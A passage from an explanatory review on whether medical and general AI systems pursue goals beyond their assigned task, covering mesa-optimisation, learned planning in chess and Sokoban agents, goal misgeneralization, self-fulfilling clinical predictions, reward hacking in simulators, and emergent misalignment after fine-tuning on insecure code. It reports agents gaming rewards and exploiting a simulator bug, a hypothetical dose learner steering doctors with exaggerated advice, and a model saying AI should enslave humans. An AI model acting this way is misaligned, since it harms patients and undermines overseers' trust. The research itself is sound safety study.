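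| System that learns treatment by reward | A reward in training, and perhaps a learned stand-in afterwards | Patients' responses to treatment | In training, and possibly in use | Usually a recommendation to a clinician | Mostly the patient's record |
| General language model with a narrow job | The prompt, plus tendencies from training | Broad, including hospitals, software and staff | Partly, and unreliably | Whatever tools the operator connects | Conversation, notes and files |

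Only the general language model could meet all five requirements without a redesign. An insulin controller pursues a definite objective, but it models only the patient's glucose. The treatment learner is the hardest to classify, because nobody wrote its policy by hand. It may have learned which dose to recommend in each situation, or it may have learned to choose doses by predicting their effects, and both could produce the same recommendations.

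### When training produces a system that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what people optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. An image classifier is generally like the cap, because training does the searching and leaves behind a network of useful rules of thumb.

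*Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training might sometimes produce a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their outputs, so a mesa-objective that gives good outputs on the training data can survive even if it differs from what the programmers specified. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network running this kind of algorithm, not to a separate agent inside it.

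Hubinger and colleagues proposed several conditions that would favour such a network. One is a task with many different situations, which they illustrate with a toy model. Suppose there are N situations, each needing its own policy, and training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that can apply x bits of search whenever it runs uses up f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

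(P − f(x))/N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability uses up 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, a network with no search gets 100 bits for each, while a network with 10 bits of search gets only 60. With 500 situations, the network without search gets 2 bits for each and the one with search gets 11. Search becomes worthwhile with more situations because training can no longer provide a good answer for every one.

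Compression could have the same effect. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a description of the route through one long maze. If training favours simple solutions, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze. Larger networks and memory between steps should also help. The presence of people should help too, because predicting what they will do involves modelling how they pursue goals, and a network could reuse that machinery to pursue goals of its own.

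Other conditions make a network less likely to learn to search. Programmers can penalise long running times, restrict the task, or build in a search procedure so that the network has less need to learn one. Training also usually improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. These are all hypotheses. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theoretical considerations instead of concrete cases, and they were certain that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers.

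A restricted task can still call for search. Suppose the ward monitor schedules the next reading for each of 30 patients in one of four time slots. There are 4³⁰ possible schedules, or about a billion billion, and the best one changes with every new set of vital signs. Training might well produce a network that searches among these schedules, which would require estimates of how quickly each patient could deteriorate and how long a nurse spends at each bed. The network would not need to represent the fact that anyone can edit the standing orders or that a technician can grant access. Its search could not find the option of editing the orders, because it only considers schedules.

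Such a monitor would be a mesa-optimiser but would still lack the model it would need to plan beyond its task. There is more reason for concern if its job includes predicting whether nurses will follow the schedule, because training would then reward the network for modelling the staff.

### Planning in chess and Sokoban

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser. Researchers have since looked for planning inside networks that play games, where the right moves and their consequences are known exactly.

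Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search procedure that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removed the search procedure and studied the network that proposes moves, which processes a position in a single pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were most likely to need look-ahead.

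Their main method was activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and Leela keeps a separate set for each square of the board. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original. Doing this in one middle layer for the square where the player's second move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. The average effect was more than three times as large as that of the most influential unrelated square. If Leela only reacted to the current position, there would be little reason for the square of a later move to matter this much.

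They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads one kind of information out of activations. It identified the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. The same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was 15% accurate, so the probe was not working out the answer by itself. They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that type, greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

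Comparing possible futures takes more than looking ahead along one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested whether Leela considers several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play a different move because of habits from training. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela favoured at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer but was gone from the final output, although the look-ahead worked normally. Most of these solutions required a sacrifice, and the later layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference for safety, the network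 solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game through reward alone, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

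The researchers used probes to decode, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent built some routes starting from the boxes and others starting from the targets, and it revised routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

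The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They inserted signals into its activations, one for "never step here" along the short route and one pointing down the long route. With these signals inserted at the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random signals of similar size. For the routes of boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Success with random signals varied widely, and the box result was much weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the agent uses these plans.

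*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since traced the planning of a Sokoban agent to particular parts of its network. The agent's solve rate also rises by 4.7% when the network receives the first view of the board ten times, which gives it longer to compute. The paper cites this as a behavioural sign of planning.

These goals concern only positions on a board. Leela receives the positions of the pieces and a few facts such as castling rights, and outputs a move. Its input doesn't describe the computer it runs on or the person who could switch it off, so its look-ahead can't produce a plan involving either. The game results make it more plausible that a system that learns to choose treatments could plan several doses ahead without anyone programming it to, but they give no reason to think it would plan to obtain a doctor's password.

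### When the learned goal is the wrong one

A system can also pursue the wrong goal without elaborate planning. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent trained with rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might skilfully head for the red objects.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed something similar with the video game CoinRun, where an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common.

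*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside an expert that always visited them in the right order, so following the expert earned full reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, despite receiving penalties.

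In both cases the reward was correct and the system kept its skill in the new setting, but used it for a different end. Neither result requires a mesa-optimiser, because "run right" and "follow the other player" could be simple habits. Such habits meet the first of the five requirements only in the weak sense that something stands in for an objective. The ward monitor that learned to aim for a clean chart is the same kind of case, because clean charts and healthy patients always went together in its training data.

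One remedy is to look for situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training in which an adversary chooses game levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does worst in levels where the two goals lead to different places, so the adversary tends to choose those. In a game with cheese that usually lies in a corner, this produced agents with the right goal when only 1% of the available levels were of this kind. Ordinary random sampling of levels was less reliable. The adversary still needs some such levels to choose from, so the supplier of the ward monitor would need records from hospitals with different charting habits, or a simulator that could imitate those habits.

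The evidence is much thinner for general-purpose models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated it as a single weak positive result and judged that the behaviour might have been random or inconsistent. The review also found the property poorly defined. The goal an agent should have learned is clear in CoinRun, where there is one coin and one reward, but it is harder to identify for a language model that has been through several kinds of training on a vast range of material.

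### Looking for goals inside a language-model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the actions and activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze drawn in text characters and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open space to dense walls. The researchers compared each move with the best move available.

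The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to a particular layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Fetching the key was a simple instrumental subgoal, although the prompt had explained what keys and doors do. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The finding is small,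 but it is relevant to models that are narrow only in their instructions, because it suggests that general training led the agent to pursue something it had not been asked to.

Next they tried to decode the agent's internal representation of the maze. A probe with one hidden layer correctly identified about 70% of the squares, and 75.7% at best. A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the same mazes. The decoded maps were blurry and showed walls poorly, but they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

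The decoded maps helped to explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. In those cases, the agent may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the maze. An observer who saw only its moves would have counted them as failures to pursue the goal.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after the model wrote out its reasoning. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Any plan beyond the next few moves was therefore only weakly encoded. Reasoning also made the map harder to decode, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had replaced its general picture of the maze with a decision about the next step.

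The study covers one fairly small model and a simple task with the whole maze in view. In early trials with hidden squares, the model backtracked pointlessly and walked towards known dead ends, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. A larger limitation is that the probes found information about the goal but did not establish that the agent used it in that form. When the researchers replaced activations in single layers at the positions they had probed, the agent's actions did not change. The actions changed only when they replaced activations across all layers at once, at the description of the maze or just before the action.

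Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that language models can fail to use much of the information they have. They tested three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, in a partly hidden grid and a simulated online shop. Their probes could use the models' activations to rank the available actions by how well they would turn out. The probe picked the better action while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations in the grid and 40% to 44% in the shop. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with real differences in value raised one model's shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452, so that model could have made better use of the information it had.

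This is much like Leela's abandoned checkmates. The ward monitor's model could contain the information that changing the standing orders would reduce alarms, yet never act on it. This is only slightly reassuring, because further training to make agents more effective could lead the model to act on it.

A separate question is how a language model keeps to a goal over many steps, since it produces text one small piece at a time and has no lasting internal state of the usual kind. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, examined a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had to write several small functions in order, such as one that checks whether a word is a palindrome. They found 122 components whose output encoded the next function before the model began to write it. When they copied this output into a program in another programming language, the model wrote code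 for the same function in that language in up to 96% of cases. This figure may be too high, because a second language model judged the results and gave credit for partial solutions.

The encoding lasted while the model wrote the function and faded towards the end. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the text written so far, and works on what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward. When they changed what these components read from the prompt halfway through a function, the model switched to a different task.

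If larger agents also work this way, stating a narrow job in the prompt is almost enough to make the goal persist. A monitor told to "keep recorded alarms low" needs no lasting desire, because the instruction is still in its prompt at every step. Deleting the instruction should then remove most of the aim, unless the agent has copied it into its own notes. Persisting through obstacles is different, and Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied don't reliably do it.

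### Is talk of goals only a way of describing behaviour?

People say a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, and the description is useful even though the device contains little more than a switch. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we attribute goals because doing so helps us predict behaviour. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask whether the ward monitor "really" has a goal. The question is especially tempting with a language model because it learned to write from people who do have goals.

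The objection has some force. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can assign an objective to anything, even a brick, by defining the objective as whatever the thing already does. Such an objective fits all of the thing's behaviour but doesn't help predict what it will do next. Watching behaviour more closely doesn't always help, because a system that follows a memorised rule and one that searches for the best action can behave identically in every situation anyone has tried.

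Interventions on a system's internals can distinguish one that searches for ways to reach a goal from one that follows stored responses. Two ward monitors could give identical advice even though one looks up each interval in a table and the other searches for the schedule with the fewest alarms. If an engineer changed the internals of both to mark twelve-hour intervals as impossible, the searching monitor should move to the next-best way of keeping alarms low, perhaps eleven-hour intervals. The table-based monitor has no way to find the next-best option, so it would return an error or an arbitrary entry. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test in Sokoban. When they changed the network's internals to block the short route, the agent solved the puzzle by the long one. The coding model likewise produced different text to do the same job when the surrounding language changed.

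A thermostat passes part of this test. If someone changes its setting, it will work toward the new temperature. But if someone disconnects the heater, it won't close a window or call a repairman. It has only one way to reach its target, while the Sokoban agent has several. Goal-directedness is probably a matter of degree, and the useful question about a medical system is how many different means it can use to reach the same goal.

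Interventions can also mislead. In the coding model, performance stayed largely intact when the researchers disabled the 122 components and dropped sharply only when they disabled 250. Had they stopped at 122, they might have wrongly concluded that the components did nothing. Luo and colleagues' probe read the values well, but pushing activations along the direction it had identified had weak and inconsistent effects. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

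This evidence doesn't settle whether a planning network wants anything the way a person does, but a system could intervene outside its task without wanting anything in that sense. Researchers can test whether a system took a step because it served the system's objective if they have access to the network and know what to look for, as they did with chess and Sokoban. A hospital that buys a monitor will often have no access to its internals, and listing every goal the monitor might have picked up is much harder than listing the squares on a board.

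## What have medical prediction and treatment-learning systems done?

A fixed predictor such as eCARTv5 doesn't choose treatments, but its scores affect patients because staff act on them. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes TREWS, a warning system for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. TREWS was used in more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so part of that gap may come from differences between the patients. But if the alerts save lives, they also change the outcomes that the system learned to predict.

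### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used the term performative prediction for cases where people's use of a model's predictions changes the data the model is predicting. The change can make a prediction come true, or it can make it false, as when a warning leads to treatment that prevents the crisis.

According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, the second case requires that someone find the prediction credible enough to use, and that the patient be in a system that responds to that use. Some of these prophecies change the outcome, while others change only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. That patient is no worse off, but the doctors don't learn whether the treatment could have worked.

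*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO, and the hospital won't find out if the technology improves enough to save them.

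*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's accuracy can rise even when its use harms patients. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

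With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model predicted a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more.

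Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, would catch the problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it changed no treatment that affected outcomes. But if the centre retrains the model on the new records, the retrained model will predict 20%. Its calibration and ranking will both look good, and neither will show that treatment could have saved 20 people.

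The proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients, where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1. Conversely, a useful model may seem to get worse as doctors prevent the deaths it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest keeping this in mind when interpreting poor results from sepsis models already in use. For example, the Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of cases in an independent validation, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, though it may simply be a weak model.

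None of this makes the predictor an agent. In the radiotherapy example, the harm comes from the centre's rule about whom to treat. It doesn't serve any objective of the model's, so the example fails the three-part test.

### When retraining favours predictable patients

Repeated retraining can introduce an objective. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model that retraining might reach. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data that result from its own use at least as well as any other model does. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces.

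The difference matters because some patients' outcomes are easier to predict than others. If a patient has a probability p of surviving and the model predicts exactly p, the average squared error is p(1 − p). In the radiotherapy example, this is 0.24 for both groups while everyone receives treatment. After the centre withdraws treatment and retrains the model, the error for fast-growing tumours falls to 0.16, so the overall average falls to 0.20. Someone who compared the two models only by their accuracy in use would choose the one under which more patients die. A drug that raised survival to 80% would reduce the error by the same amount, because accuracy improves when outcomes become more certain, whether good or bad.

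Ordinary retraining does not search for this advantage, because it takes the latest records as given and fits the model to them without comparing how different predictions would affect patients. This is true even if the cancer centre's model ends up stable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests limiting the feedback by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The incentive takes effect when a process compares several models after deployment and keeps the best performers, as when the ward monitor's supplier keeps the version with the fewest alarms.

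Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such a process would find the advantage. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they wanted to know which training methods would lead the learner to act on it.

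In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, both averaging zero. The best honest prediction for each was zero, but if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second gives an error of about 1.25 on the first and none on the second, so the program does better overall by deliberately making a worse prediction.

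Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of success but added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often learned to make the bad prediction.

Their other test was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the program's score in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead, so the program was giving up points now for more points later. Even a program trained with a simpler method, without a population, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five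 runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in rounds where its earlier cooperation had already raised the score, and it attributed the higher score to its current move. Designers who set a short planning horizon may therefore get a system that behaves as if it had a longer one.

The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners among copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This brought the behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed its users' interests faster and further. A hospital group could try something similar by rotating competing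 versions of a monitor between wards, but the news result gives little reason to rely on it.

Of the predictors in this section, this one comes closest to intervening outside its task. Its job was to predict numbers, but it changed them without being asked, and the change persisted because it improved the score. However, the program could influence the numbers only through its predictions, and the researchers had built that route into the test. Also, the process that compared the learners was what selected for this behavior. A finished learner would keep predicting more than 0.5 even if that stopped helping, so it pursues the advantage only in a weak sense.

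### A wrong target in real use

A predictor can cause widespread harm even without feedback if its developers train it to predict the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

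Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with measures of health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

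The program predicted cost well and did nothing outside its task, but cost was a badly chosen target. The label "risk score" may have made the mistake harder to see, because a doctor can't tell from it what the patient is at risk of. Kernahan and colleagues found the same problem in published designs for clinical tools, where imprecise descriptions of what a model does can hide that it fails to address the clinical goal.

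### The AI Clinician

Systems that learn treatment from rewards have an explicit objective and choose actions to serve it. The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Doctors treat septic shock with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

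*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in a database of Boston hospitals. Its developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 groups, or states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. At the end, the program gained 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

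The developers used the records to estimate how often each dose in each state led to each other state. They then worked backwards from the final points to find the dose with the highest expected reward in every state. The resulting policy plans over a patient's whole course of treatment and recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given on average.

To test it, the developers compared its advice with what doctors had done for patients it had not learned from. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower when doctors' doses matched the program's suggestions. That gap can appear even if the advice is worthless. Suppose 100 mild cases have 5% mortality and 100 severe cases have 40% mortality, regardless of dose. If doctors match the program in 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones, mortality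 is 12% among patients whose doses matched and 33% among the rest.

Researchers can adjust for severity if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, makes this the first question to ask about any such system. Krueger and colleagues recount how a pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A system that learned treatment from the same records could learn to recommend less care for asthmatics.

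Gottesman and colleagues also asked how many patients the evaluation depended on. The usual method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. If doctors choose the policy's exact dose half the time and a patient's stay has ten blocks, only about one patient in 1,000 will match throughout, so a test set of 3,400 patients will contain about three. Evaluators can soften the policy so that near matches count too, but a few patients may still determine the result.

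The records also contain little data where the policy departs from normal practice. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 state-action pairs. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. If the remaining 15% of decisions were spread evenly over the 20 actions that include a vasopressor, each action would account for less than 1% of the data. Clinicians in that study gave no treatment about 25% of the time, and every learned policy recommended this less often. The records alone can't settle whether clinicians withheld treatment too often or the policies recommended it too often.

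In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues looked at the doses the program would have recommended for individual patients, and doubted that these amounted to a sensible course of treatment. An average over thousands of patients can hide such problems.

Later work has mostly kept the same design. In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) learned a policy from records at 14 Pennsylvania hospitals. Their design again used four-hour blocks, a five-by-five grid of doses, a reward for 90-day survival and evaluation by importance sampling. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, discusses such policies alongside tools that only forecast how much fluid a patient will need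 or how well the patient will respond to it.

The experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* studied intensive care doctors rather than patient records. The doctors chose doses for written cases, sometimes after seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion. The suggestion changed what they prescribed, and adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. None of these sepsis studies let a policy set doses on a ward, so they don't show whether patients would do better. Wang and colleagues have gone further in that respect by testing their insulin program in a 16-patient trial.

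The AI Clinician did nothing outside its task. It can only recommend two doses, and its reward was a reasonable stand-in for what doctors want. If its advice is bad, the likely causes are missing information and scarce data.

A successor to the AI Clinician that kept learning while doctors used it could come closer to acting on goals beyond its task. Suppose doctors always give a dose halfway between their own choice and the program's suggestion. If a doctor would give 6 units and the program calculates that 10 would be best, suggesting 14 gets the patient 10. A program rewarded for patients' survival could learn to exaggerate in this way, and it would then be steering the doctor instead of reporting the dose it calculated to be best. The original AI Clinician could not have learned this, because the doctors in its training data had never seen its advice.

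### Misspecified rewards in simulated patients and epidemics

It would be unethical to treat patients with a system whose reward is known to be wrong, so researchers have used simulators. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained programs on a proxy reward and scored them on a "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted. They varied the programs' capability, mainly by changing the network's size.

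Their glucose simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. The proxy reward measured the risk of dangerous glucose levels. The true reward was the cost of treatment for a patient who cannot afford much insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of low blood sugar further, but they used more insulin and their treatment cost more overall. The study priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units.

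Calling this policy misaligned is odd, since it gave the patient safer glucose levels. The example depends on the patient caring more about money than risk, but many patients and doctors would prefer the larger network.

The pandemic simulator models an outbreak in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day, the program receives test results and can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The proxy reward covered public health and the economy but left out the political cost of unpopular measures. Smaller networks tightened restrictions only after visible signs of infection. Larger ones imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the public might not accept strict rules while hospitals were still quiet, though some epidemiologists would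 call it good policy.

The pandemic program's true score dropped sharply once its network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The glucose policy showed no sudden change. They tried nine misspecified rewards in all, including some for traffic and a video game. With five of the nine, more capable programs had lower true scores, and in four of those five the change was sudden. The proxy and true rewards usually rose and fell together, so a proxy can look reasonable in ordinary conditions and still fail when a stronger program optimises it. A hospital's tests of a small model may therefore be a poor guide to how a larger model trained on the same reward will behave.

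*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulators but reversed the glucose rewards, treating the patient's health as the true reward and using a proxy that put too much weight on saving money on insulin. This is much closer to what a doctor would fear. The paper also defined reward hacking more precisely. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as current practice, but a program trained on the proxy does worse than that base policy on the true reward.

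Their glucose results, in thousands of points, are medians over five runs. Scores closer to zero are better for the patient.

| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without restraint | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to the base policy's doses | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to the base policy's doses and glucose levels | −47.6 |
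| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

The unrestrained program did about eight times worse than the base policy. The last two restrained versions differ because small changes in dosing accumulate. If a program gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step, every dose can look almost normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift raises a penalty for unusual glucose levels much more than a penalty for unusual doses.

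Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much protection such a penalty gives. If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1, but if χ² is 4 the formula gives −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. A good proxy score is therefore weaker evidence of real improvement the further a program moves from familiar practice. The protection also holds the program close to existing practice even where a very different treatment would be better. In the pandemic simulator, the best restrained policy scored −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the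 base policy and −2.7 for a program trained on the true reward.

All the health policies in these experiments pursued a wrong target within their task. Some agents in Pan and colleagues' video game came a little closer to acting outside it. The agents were rewarded for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and some exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. They used a flaw in the simulation itself, although they reached it with the ordinary controls. The health simulators offered much less room for this. The glucose program could only set a dose of insulin, and the pandemic program could only change the level of restrictions, so neither experiment could have shown a program using a password, a message or a settings page to raise its score.

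## Does a general model stay within its job when it is trained for or assigned to one task?

A general language model can act outside its task in many more ways than a glucose controller can. Developers usually narrow such a model either by training it further on examples of the job (fine-tuning) or by only giving it instructions. Both methods have gone wrong in experiments. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can change how a model answers unrelated questions, and a model given only instructions may continue a task when a sensible employee would stop.

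### A model trained to write insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found the first problem by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests and answers. The requests were for ordinary things, such as a function that copies a file, but the answers contained undisclosed security flaws.

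Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of the study's publication in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The model also gave harmful answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some of these answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

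Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

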